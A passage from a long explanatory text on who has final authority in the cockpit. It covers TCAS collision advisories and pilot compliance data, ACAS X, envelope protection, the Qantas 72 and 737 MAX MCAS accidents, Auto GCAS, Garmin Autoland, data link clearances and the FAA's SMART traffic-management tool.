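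The written guidance was contradictory. An ICAO document told crews never to manoeuvre opposite to an advisory, but this rule was in an annex of mostly technical specifications. The procedures that pilots were more likely to know said that nothing in them should stop a captain from "exercising their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller came first. European guidance from 1998 said that a pilot who received conflicting orders should follow the advisory, but it had no legal force for either airline.

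In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow an advisory whether the contrary instruction came before, during or after it. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003. According to OPSGROUP, crews must now follow an advisory unless a greater danger, such as high ground or a stall, would threaten the aircraft. In its final report, the BFU added a stricter rule that even a crew that can't comply should never manoeuvre the opposite way.

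Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller stops giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path, and isn't responsible for separating it from other traffic affected by the manoeuvre until the crew report that they are returning to their clearance. This depends on the crew finding time to speak, and at Überlingen 23 seconds passed before a crew reported an advisory.

This is hard to reconcile with the pilot's final authority. In the United States, section 91.123 protects a pilot who leaves a clearance to follow a TCAS advisory, but doesn't by itself require pilots to follow one. The BFU accepted that the captain should in principle have the last word, but said that in those seconds the captain "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". That argument is convincing on whether to climb or descend. The order TCAS gives the other aircraft is based on this crew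 following theirs, and no pilot can see that from the cockpit. A crew that uses its own judgement and goes the other way is guessing what the other crew will do.

### How often crews comply

Crews often don't follow collision advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going on Up There?*, studied radar recordings from nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. They found that crews followed 38 per cent of advisories. In 58 per cent of cases crews flew the opposite way or fell short of the order, and in the rest they presumably climbed or descended too fast. According to the slides of *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020), the recordings covered 365 days and the analysts counted only advisories that the aircraft's own transponder had confirmed. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international controllers' federation IFATCA, puts opposite manoeuvres alone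 at 34 per cent.

Some of these crews responded correctly but late. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, though crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. The delay matters because TCAS allows five seconds for a response, and 12 seconds is a third of the time available in the example above.

Pilots complied least with plain advisories to climb or descend. FlightGlobal reports that compliance never exceeded 30 per cent, however long the advisory lasted. About half the crews didn't reach the required vertical speed, even with a generous margin, and up to 22 per cent went the wrong way. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that its study can't directly determine how much this reduces safety.

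In the newest edition, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) again conclude that crews often fly advisories incorrectly. They add that some aircraft operate every day with TCAS out of service or set to give traffic alerts only. IFATCA describes the 38 per cent result as consistent with earlier studies.

Pilots report following advisories much more often than the radar data show. In a survey by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, summarised in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, 3,800 pilots from 95 countries reported that they hadn't followed 15 per cent of advisories and had gone the opposite way in 6 per cent. A pilot who responded late and too gently would probably remember having complied, so the radar figures are a better guide to what aircraft do. The survey is more useful for explaining why pilots don't follow advisories, which the radar study didn't examine. One reason is limited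 training. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots train for the rarer advisories, such as a climb through the other aircraft's height, only about 30 per cent of the time.

Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it, and about 62 when both carry it and both crews respond. A crew that ignores its advisory loses much of that added protection. A crew that maneuvers opposite to its advisory may face a greater risk than if neither aircraft had TCAS, as the Tupolev's crew did.

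### When ignoring an advisory makes sense

Some advisories are unnecessary because TCAS projects each aircraft's path in a straight line and has no information about its clearance. For example, a jet may be climbing at 2,000 feet a minute, safely cleared to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft that is about to cross above it. When the jet has 150 feet left to climb, it is 1,150 feet below the other aircraft, and a straight line would take it to the same height in about 34 seconds. That is inside the threshold for an advisory, even though the crew know they are about to level off.

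Busy airspace around airports produces many alerts of this sort, particularly where pilots are keeping apart by eye. A crew that has had several needless advisories may reasonably doubt the next one, much as the Washington controller had grown used to an alarm that kept sounding. Airbus's TCAP function reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace, which may improve compliance more than another reminder to pilots would.

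In the survey, the most common reason pilots didn't follow an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft, which accounted for 45 per cent of cases. That can be a good reason in daylight and at low closing speeds. Under American guidance from 2001, a crew could disregard an advisory if they had definitely identified the traffic and could keep clear of it, but they then took responsibility for the outcome.

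At high altitude or at night, seeing the other aircraft is a poor reason to go against the alarm. The Tupolev's commander said he had the Boeing in sight nearly a minute before the collision. When the advisory sounded, the Boeing would have looked about as big as a two-millimetre dot seen from a metre away, and with only its lights visible there was no way to tell whether it was slightly above or below. A pilot also can't be sure that the aircraft in the window is the one that set off the alarm.

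The clearest cases for not following a collision advisory are high ground, a stall and a ground-proximity warning. In these cases the crew are weighing one danger against another rather than doubting the alarm. Even then, holding level is far safer than climbing or descending against the advisory, because it still leaves the other aircraft room to avoid them.

### ACAS X: choosing by cost

TCAS consists largely of many hand-written if-then rules. Engineers who tried to reduce needless alerts found that changing one rule could alter the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that were hard to predict. In the early 2010s, the FAA began supporting a replacement, ACAS X.

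ACAS X looks up its orders in a table of costs. For vertical manoeuvres, the table covers combinations of five quantities:

- the difference in height,
- the vertical speed of each aircraft (two quantities),
- the previous advisory, and
- the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally.

For each combination, the table lists the cost of every available order, including no order at all, and ACAS X issues the cheapest.

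The designers set a large penalty for a collision and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then fills in the table by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of collision. For one step before the collision, it calculates the average penalty that each advisory would lead to, allowing for pilots who respond late and other aircraft that change course unexpectedly. It uses those results to calculate the penalties for two steps before, and so on.

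Suppose, using invented numbers, that ACAS X assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 10 to an advisory. If the risk of collision is 0.05 per cent without an advisory and 0.01 per cent with one, the expected penalty is 5 without the advisory and 1 + 10 = 11 with it, so ACAS X stays silent. If the risks are 0.5 and 0.1 per cent, the expected penalties are 50 and 10 + 10 = 20, so it issues the advisory.

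Measurements of the other aircraft's position and speed are never exact, so ACAS X considers a range of possible situations and adds up their penalties, weighted by probability. TCAS instead uses a single best estimate.

The table produces some behaviour that people would probably not write as a rule. If two aircraft are level at nearly the same height and there is still time, ACAS X may wait until it's clearer which one will end up higher. If a collision is too close for climbing or descending to prevent it, ACAS X issues no order, because an order would add a penalty without changing the outcome.

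Before approval, the developers spent 15 months adjusting the system against simulated encounters, flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, and then had airline pilots use it for nine months across the United States. The version for airliners issues the same vertical orders as TCAS and coordinates in the same way, so an aircraft with one can avoid an aircraft with the other. (Other versions, for helicopters and uncrewed aircraft, have different sets of manoeuvres.)

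A pilot can't find out why ACAS X issued an alert, but no pilot has time to check TCAS's reasons either. The change matters more to the people who approve the system, because they no longer have a rule they can read and object to. They can still dispute the penalties, which people set by judging how many needless alerts are worth one avoided collision.

### Letting the autopilot obey

On most aircraft, the pilot still has to disconnect the autopilot and fly the advisory by hand. Airbus offers a function that flies it through the autopilot, or guides the pilot in flying it manually if the autopilot is off. According to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, a reposted press article, the A380 and A350 can start the climb or descent without any action from the crew. Airbus chose this design partly because it feared pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

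The evidence on whether automatic flying helps is thin and mixed. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of test runs. Automatic flying and training both raised that figure, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. But automatic flying greatly reduced compliance with orders to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. This is probably because climbing towards an aircraft above looks wrong, and a pilot who sees the autopilot doing it may well take over.

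In every earlier case of a refused instruction, the pilot was the check on the controller. With TCAS, the pilot follows an automated command that overrides the controller's instruction. The reasons for giving a machine this much authority apply only in narrow circumstances. TCAS acts only after separation has broken down, in the last half-minute or so, and only by moving the aircraft up or down. It measures the distance for itself and coordinates with the other aircraft, which neither pilot nor controller can do in the time available. None of this applies to an instruction to fly towards a storm ten minutes away, and the pilot probably has better information about the storm than any machine on the ground.

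TCAS is not completely independent of the controller's screen, because both get the other aircraft's height from the same transponder, and a wrong height could cause errors in both. Airliners at the time of the Überlingen collision also carried only one TCAS unit, so there was no second one to compare it with. It is therefore of some value that a pilot can refuse TCAS instructions, but five seconds is hardly enough time to discover that the height is wrong. A crew can, however, recognise another warning that quickly, such as one for an approaching stall.

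For this narrow task, it seems better to have the aircraft fly the avoidance manoeuvre automatically and let the pilots disconnect the automation. The pilots then do not have to approve the manoeuvre, but they can still take over if they recognise a worse danger. If they are startled or arguing about whom to obey, the aircraft will already be moving in the right direction.

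## When the flight computer overrules the pilot

On an airliner that flies collision advisories automatically, the crew can take over by disconnecting the autopilot. Several other aircraft systems move the controls without the crew's consent, and some are much harder to stop. Whether such a system saves an aircraft or endangers it depends largely on what triggers it, what data it uses, how the pilot finds out that it has acted, and how the pilot can stop it.

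### Hard limits and soft limits

In older airliners, cables and hydraulics link the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how far to move each surface. Designers can therefore program the computers to keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. Engineers call this envelope protection.

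One of the most important limits is on *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a point. Beyond that point the wing stalls, meaning the air stops following its upper surface and much of the lift disappears. Small vanes near the nose measure the angle.

Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, the pilot of a fly-by-wire Airbus can't bank beyond 67 degrees, raise the nose beyond 30 degrees, or pull more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity) with the flaps up, however far they move the sidestick. If the angle of attack gets too high, the computers lower the nose.

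Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, use soft limits. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel pushes back towards level, but a pilot who applies more force can keep rolling. The control column likewise gets harder to pull back as the aircraft approaches a stall.

The case for hard limits is that they let a frightened pilot use the aircraft's full performance. A crew who hear a ground-proximity warning can pull the sidestick all the way back at once, and the computers will hold the wing just short of a stall. Without a hard limit, the crew have to judge by feel how hard to pull to clear the terrain without stalling.

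Supporters of soft limits argue that designers can't foresee every emergency. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet above the Pacific. The crew pulled out at about 5 g, twice the load that engineers expect an airliner to meet in service. The pull-out bent the wings and tore pieces off the tail, but the aircraft landed safely. With a hard limit of 2.5 g, it might have hit the sea. Defenders of hard limits can reply that a limit on bank angle would probably have stopped the aircraft from rolling over.

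Hard limits work better when the pilot is wrong, but soft limits work better when the computer is wrong. Soft limits also give the pilot more information, because the pilot can feel the wheel pushing back. An Airbus sidestick doesn't push back this way, so the pilot may notice a limit only when the aircraft doesn't do what they commanded. If a hard limit is based on a false reading, the pilot can't override it by using more force on the sidestick.

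### Qantas 72: two seconds without control

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 with 315 people on board was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected, and false stall and overspeed warnings sounded. None of the messages on the crew's displays indicated a problem with the flight controls.

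Two minutes later, the nose dropped. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but it had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain returned it to its previous altitude. Less than three minutes after the first drop, the nose dropped again, and this time the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

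The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, and its computers compared them 25 times a second. They normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. When either one strayed too far from the middle value of the three, they did the following:

- They ignored the new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
- If the error lasted more than one second, they rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
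- At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took the next reading without comparing it with the others.

The weakness was in the last step. The faulty unit sent a false spike that lasted less than a second, so the computers didn't reject it. It then sent a second spike that was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. Sensor 1 read 50.6 degrees, while sensor 2 correctly read 2.3. The average was about 26 degrees, far beyond the stall angle, so the computers ordered the nose down.

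The false readings probably arose because the unit sometimes attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. To guard against computer failures and coding errors, Airbus had designed the system with five computers, paired channels that checked each other, and software written by separate teams. But here the computers correctly followed a specification with a gap in it.

The crew had no way to stop the manoeuvre, but limits built in by the designers kept it from being worse. The command lasted less than two seconds. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acts only after the reading has been high for two seconds, by which time the computers would have rejected the faulty unit. Airbus also simulated the failure just above 500 feet, and the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that this flaw could have caused anything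 worse than the injuries on Qantas 72. That flight was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, and Airbus has since redesigned the logic.

Airbus had also considered that two sensors might go wrong together by the same amount, causing the computers to discard the correct third one, but judged this "extremely improbable". In November 2014, two sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar angles as it climbed away from Bilbao. The computers lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent by holding the sidestick back. They removed the false protection by switching off an air data unit, which put the computers into a simpler mode. A crew can get past a hard limit, but only if they know the system and have time to use that knowledge. The simpler mode has its own dangers, as the 2009 crash of Air France 447 showed.

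### MCAS: one sensor and a hidden function

The Boeing 737 MAX isn't fully fly-by-wire, and its pilots move the main controls much as they did on older 737s. But Boeing fitted it with larger engines, which made the control column too light as the aircraft approached a stall. To fix this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous model that pilots wouldn't need simulator training to switch.

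MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that pivots to balance the aircraft. Adjusting it is called trimming, and pilots normally do it with thumb switches on the control wheel. If the stabiliser is trimmed much too far nose-down, the pilot has to pull on the column to hold the nose up, and the force needed can become very large.

The software acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was high. It took the angle from one of the aircraft's two vanes, alternating between them from flight to flight. At low speed, it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at about 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement took around nine seconds.

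Pilots had little chance of recognising MCAS when it activated, because their manuals and training didn't mention it. The only direct sign was the trim wheels turning beside their knees. Boeing had meant every MAX to have an alert showing that the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed. By mistake, the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about a fifth of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided it didn't affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

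On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop the stabiliser from trimming nose-down by pulling back on the column. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that cutoff whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back, the most natural reaction to a dropping nose, therefore no longer stopped the nose-down trim.

The thumb switches stopped MCAS but also reset it. If the angle still read high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. This did no harm if the pilot fully undid each movement, but a pilot who pressed the switch only briefly would undo a little of the movement before MCAS added another.

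To stop MCAS permanently, a pilot had to recognise the problem as a *runaway stabiliser*, use the thumb switches to trim the aircraft back to balance, and then flip the cutout switches behind the thrust levers. The cutout switches removed power from the stabiliser motor, which also disabled the thumb switches, so the pilots then had to trim by turning the trim wheels by hand.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would do all this reliably and begin to react within three seconds. It rated an unwanted MCAS movement as a "major" hazard, which is two steps below the worst category and doesn't require a detailed analysis of what could cause the failure. Simulator tests covered a movement of only 0.6 degrees, the original maximum, and didn't include a false reading from a vane. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one.

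### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali replaced the left vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement was misaligned by 21 degrees, and the test after installation did not reveal this. MCAS activated repeatedly on the next flight, to Jakarta. The crew flipped the cutout switches and completed the flight, but they did not report that they had used the switches or that the stall warning had shaken the captain's control column throughout.

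The next morning, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft with 189 people on board. The control column began to shake as the nose wheel left the ground. The two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. When the flaps came up, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The captain pulled back within two seconds but didn't use the trim switch until the stabiliser stopped. The crew then lowered the flaps again, which happened to disable MCAS. About two minutes later they raised them, apparently without connecting the flaps to the problem.

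Over the next five minutes, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down 21 times, and each time the captain trimmed it back. The first officer was searching the handbook for the unreliable airspeed checklist. He had told controllers about a flight control problem, but they still gave the flight seven heading changes in that time, and he acknowledged them. Saying "unable" or "stand by" might have freed some of his attention for the trim wheels.

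The captain then gave the first officer control, apparently without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The trim was at 5.4 when MCAS next activated, on a scale from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17.

| Time (UTC) | What moved the stabiliser | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:08 | First officer, 1 second | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 |
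| 23:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 |

By then the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force (about 42 kilograms), but it wasn't enough. The aircraft hit the sea seconds later, killing everyone on board. The captain had kept it flying by pressing the switch for about five or six seconds at a time, but most of the first officer's presses were too short.

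### Ethiopian 302

After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond to unwanted stabiliser movements, and airlines learned that MCAS existed. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi, and its left vane began giving a false reading almost immediately. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew reported a "flight control problem" shortly before the aircraft hit the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

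This crew did use the cutout switches. But the stabiliser was already well out of balance, the engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying very fast. The force of the air on the tail made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand, and the thumb switches no longer had power. The flight recorder later registered electric trim inputs, so the crew must have switched the power back on. They pressed the thumb switches only briefly, and about five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived.

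The investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian report, which gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS because of the false reading. The NTSB objected that the report's criticism of the lack of information for crews was misleading, since Boeing had sent that information to every operator four months earlier. It also concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the vane off. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB thought the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, but adds that regulators had required airlines to give pilots instructions, not formal training.

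The Lion Air crew on the flight from Bali used the procedure successfully, but of the three crews known to have faced MCAS acting on a false angle-of-attack reading in airline service, only that one landed safely. Boeing's analysis had treated pilots as a nearly certain check on the software, but they were unreliable, partly because the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off alarms that distracted them.

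### What Boeing changed

The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020. Its directive required four design changes, including new flight control software and a working alert for disagreeing vanes, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. Boeing says that MCAS now activates only if both vanes agree, responds only once to a false reading, and can never move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the column. Aviation Today (2020) reports that airlines also had to reroute some stabiliser wiring, test the vanes and make a check flight before returning each aircraft to service.

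Two vanes are enough for this design, although comparing them can't show which one is wrong. If they disagree by more than a few degrees, MCAS stays off, and the controls feel slightly lighter near a stall. Airbus needs three sensors because its protection has to keep working after one fails. The redesign also no longer depends on the crew diagnosing a fault quickly. Even a crew who have never heard of MCAS should now be able to hold the nose up by pulling back.

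### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Automatic ground collision avoidance, or Auto GCAS, takes over from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. Weber (2024) writes in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths come from crashes of this kind, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. The pilot may be unconscious from hard turning, disoriented, or concentrating on a target. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014.

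Auto GCAS continually works out the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the escape path is about to touch the ground, allowing for a safety margin, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. Marks on the pilot's head-up display move together as that moment approaches. The system relies on the aircraft's navigation and the map, so it can't avoid anything the map doesn't show.

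An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots loses about 600 feet of height every second. A 5 g pull-up from that dive takes nearly 1,600 feet, so the system has to act at that height plus its margin. If it needed the pilot's consent and the pilot took two seconds to respond, the request would have to come 1,200 feet higher. Pilots on attack runs would routinely reach that height on purpose, and they would learn to ignore the request or switch the system off.

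For this reason the system acts as late as it can. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, lists as a design rule that Auto GCAS should activate only when needed to prevent a collision. A pilot who is still in control has almost always pulled up by then, so the system rarely overrules a pilot who knows what they are doing. Defence Blog notes that the system needs no action from the pilot but has an override.

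According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Auto GCAS saved two pilots within four months of entering service. In the first save, it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. In another, a pilot from an allied country blacked out during a training manoeuvre, and the system rolled the aircraft upright. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* with 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, but saves are fairly easy to verify from flight data. The laboratory's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes is an estimate and deserves more caution.

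### Garmin's emergency landing system

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot after a few seconds, which doesn't help if the pilot never recovers. Garmin's Autoland, for private and business aircraft, chooses an airport, flies there, broadcasts its plan over the radio, lands and stops on the runway. It doesn't act on controllers' instructions, so they have to clear other traffic out of its way.

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button. *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the E1000 AX, a single-engine turboprop, has several of these buttons around the cabin. Autoland can also start by itself, for example when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. The pilot can cancel it with the ordinary autopilot disconnect button. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use in a real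 emergency.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure over Colorado. According to the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, the pressure loss triggered Autoland automatically. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, based on distance and runway length, and sent the tower a message that the plane would land in 19 minutes.

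The pilots were conscious, put on their oxygen masks and chose to leave the system on. The operator's chief executive said they wanted to minimize uncertainty and were ready to take over if anything went wrong. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* adds that controllers hadn't been able to reach the pilots. According to Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*, Autoland's message had referred to crew incapacitation, which caused some initial confusion about whether the pilots had passed out.

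The decision was sensible because lack of oxygen impairs judgement before people notice it, so two pilots who had just lost cabin pressure had good reason to distrust their own fitness to fly. They could watch the approach with little to do and still take over with one button. The flight also showed that Autoland can wrongly report that a crew is incapacitated. That did little harm here, because pilots who are awake can cancel Autoland, but controllers who hear the message can't tell whether it is true.

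### Correcting the machine and correcting the pilot

| System | Trigger | Data | How the pilot finds out | How the pilot stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus stall protection | High angle of attack | Three sensors, compared | The aircraft doesn't follow the sidestick | No direct override; the crew can switch off air data units |
| MCAS, original | High angle of attack, flaps up, flying by hand | One sensor | Trim wheels turn and the column gets heavy | Thumb switches interrupt it; cutout switches end it |
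| MCAS, redesigned | Same | Two sensors that must agree | Same, plus an alert if the sensors disagree | Pulling on the column is enough to hold the nose up |
| Auto GCAS | Escape path about to touch the ground | Navigation and terrain map | Marks on the display, then the pull-up | Override |
| Garmin Autoland | Button, lost cabin pressure or no pilot activity | Aircraft sensors, satellite position, airport data | Displays and voice messages | Autopilot disconnect button |

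Pilots can most easily correct an automated system that is wrong when the control for stopping it is simple and takes away no other function. Autoland's disconnect button works this way, but the MCAS cutout switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim when they needed it most.

A stop control is useless, however, if the machine does its damage faster than a person can react. The Qantas captain reacted immediately and still had no control for nearly two seconds. For fast systems, the designer has to limit in advance how far, how long and how often the machine can act. The original MCAS limited the size of each movement but not the number of movements.

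A machine meant to correct a disabled pilot needs nearly the opposite features. It has to start without the pilot's consent, and it must not stop because a collapsed pilot accidentally pushes the controls. Soft limits are weak here because a force sensor can't distinguish a determined pilot from an unconscious one. A separate button or switch that someone has to press deliberately is a better override.

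It also helps if the system doesn't have to assess the pilot's condition. Auto GCAS only has to detect that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the right response is the same whether the pilot has fainted or is looking at the wrong thing. Autoland has to determine that the pilot can't fly, which is much harder, but a healthy pilot has minutes to correct it. MCAS relied on a high reading from one vane, which was weak evidence that the aircraft was near a stall, and the crew had only seconds to work out that the reading was false.

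## Instructions written and sent by software

The faulty MCAS software ran on board the aircraft, and the crew could reach the switches that cut it out. Software on the ground could also move an aircraft by taking over the controller's job of writing instructions. The pilot can still refuse as long as someone has to accept each instruction, but the controller, who knows where the other traffic is, may not have reviewed the instruction first.

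### Five steps from advice to direct machine control

Suppose two airliners will cross at the same height in eight minutes, and software proposes a left turn for one of them. The turn would keep them apart, but it leads towards a thunderstorm and a third aircraft whose path the software has predicted wrongly. Whether anyone catches either problem depends on how much the software does by itself.

| What the software does | Who can stop the turn before it starts | What they know | How long they have |
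|---|---|---|---|
| Advises a controller | Controller, then pilot | Controller: the traffic. Pilot: the weather and the aircraft | Minutes |
| Drafts a message that a controller sends | Controller, then pilot | The same, but the controller starts from a finished answer | Minutes, though sending takes a second |
| Sends the message, which a pilot accepts | Pilot | The weather and the aircraft, but little about the traffic | Under two minutes for a typical European text message |
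| Sends the message, and the pilot's acceptance loads it into the flight computer | Pilot | The same | The same, but one button press now does two jobs |
| Turns the aircraft without acceptance | Nobody | The pilot may notice the turn once it has begun | Seconds, to disconnect the autopilot |

When the software sends messages by itself, no controller checks for the third aircraft first. A controller may still be watching the screen and may veto the instruction by radio, but this works only if the controller notices the problem in time. The pilot can still refuse because of the storm. If a machine controls the aircraft directly, nobody checks for the storm before the turn begins either.

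A controller has to look at the traffic to work out a turn. When software drafts the turn, the controller still presses the button to send it, but can do so without looking, and people tend to check reliable software less and less.

Loading an instruction automatically when the pilot accepts it also removes a chance to notice a problem. A pilot who accepts a heading today usually has to dial it into the autopilot, and may notice while doing so that the new heading points at a cloud.

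### Data link: from message to movement

Data link already provides most of what software would need to send its own instructions. An exchange goes like this:

1. **Logon.** The crew enter the control centre's code and their flight's details, and the ground computer matches them to a flight plan. OPSGROUP described the American move to a single code, KUSA, for all domestic airspace.
2. **Message.** The controller picks a standard phrase from a menu, adds a level or a route, and sends it.
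3. **Display.** A chime sounds and the text appears on a cockpit screen, where both pilots should read it before either replies.
4. **Reply.** The crew press "WILCO" (will comply), "UNABLE" or "STANDBY". After "UNABLE", the old clearance stays in force. "STANDBY" keeps the question open.
5. **Time limit.** In the system that most European airliners use at cruising height, the crew have about 100 seconds to answer. After that the message lapses, and the controller goes back to the radio.
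6. **Action.** For a new level, the pilot normally dials the number into the autopilot. For a new route, the pilot can load the message into the flight computer, which displays the change as a proposal until the pilot activates it.

According to NASA, pilots at some American airports confirm a departure clearance by pressing a button, which sends the reply to the controller's screen. This avoids a long transmission and readback on a crowded frequency.

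Data link is too slow for emergencies. Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each would close by 25 nautical miles before a 100-second time limit ran out, so controllers give urgent turns by voice.

Instructions sent as text can't be misheard. Radio interference removed the word "circling" from the message to the Army helicopter in Washington, and a text message would have arrived whole or not at all. Text also changes how a pilot refuses. Avianca's first officer said "I guess so" to a detour his plane didn't have enough fuel for, and a data link panel has no button for such a hesitant reply.

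But "WILCO" is a weaker check than a readback. A pilot who misreads 35,000 feet as 33,000 presses the same button as one who read it correctly. Other crews can't see the message, so they can't catch a mistake in it.

Some errors occur only with data link. OPSGROUP has reported on crews confused by new routes sent to them over the North Atlantic. Such a message can clear a flight to a distant point "via route clearance" but show the route only after the crew load it, so a crew who read only the text may fly straight to that point. Messages can also arrive late. In 2017, because of a faulty satellite link, an Alaska Airlines aircraft received a climb instruction meant for its previous flight. The crew took it as genuine and climbed.

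These individual cases show that "accepted by the pilot" can mean several things, though not how often such errors happen. The Alaska crew accepted an instruction that was reasonable for the aircraft and wrong only for the time, and nothing in the cockpit would have alerted them to the error.

### SMART: advice about traffic flow

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), the most prominent new American system, is further from the cockpit than any step in the table. It advises traffic managers, who balance the number of flights against the capacity of airports and airspace but don't turn individual aircraft away from each other.

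In June 2026 the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, to build SMART and the larger flow-management system behind it. The FAA's announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes software that adjusts schedules and routes before aircraft depart. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* reports that the 12-year, $875 million contract covers both systems.

SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. It forecasts where too many flights will arrive at once and recommends other routes or departure times. Davis explains in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that it uses predictive machine learning, not the generative kind behind chatbots. Specialists in a 24-hour operations centre review each recommendation, and local facilities can reject it.

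The FAA says SMART cannot take control of an aircraft and that controllers remain responsible for separation. Its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls the system a "planning layer". Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the company that builds SMART, goes a little further. "The machine never makes a decision," he told NPR in an interview published in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). He compared SMART to a chess aid that lets traffic managers see four or five moves ahead.

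The controllers' union, NATCA, said at the launch that it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so couldn't judge its effect on controllers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Dave Riley, a former FAA controller, called SMART a step in the right direction but thought the agency was overstating how much it would help passengers, since it does nothing about the shortage of controllers.

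The FAA began limited use of an AI-assisted traffic management tool around Washington on 21 September 2026. Don Beyer, the congressman whose district includes Reagan National airport, objected to the FAA using his constituents as "guinea pigs". *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the tool covered all 22 American en route centres by 12 November.

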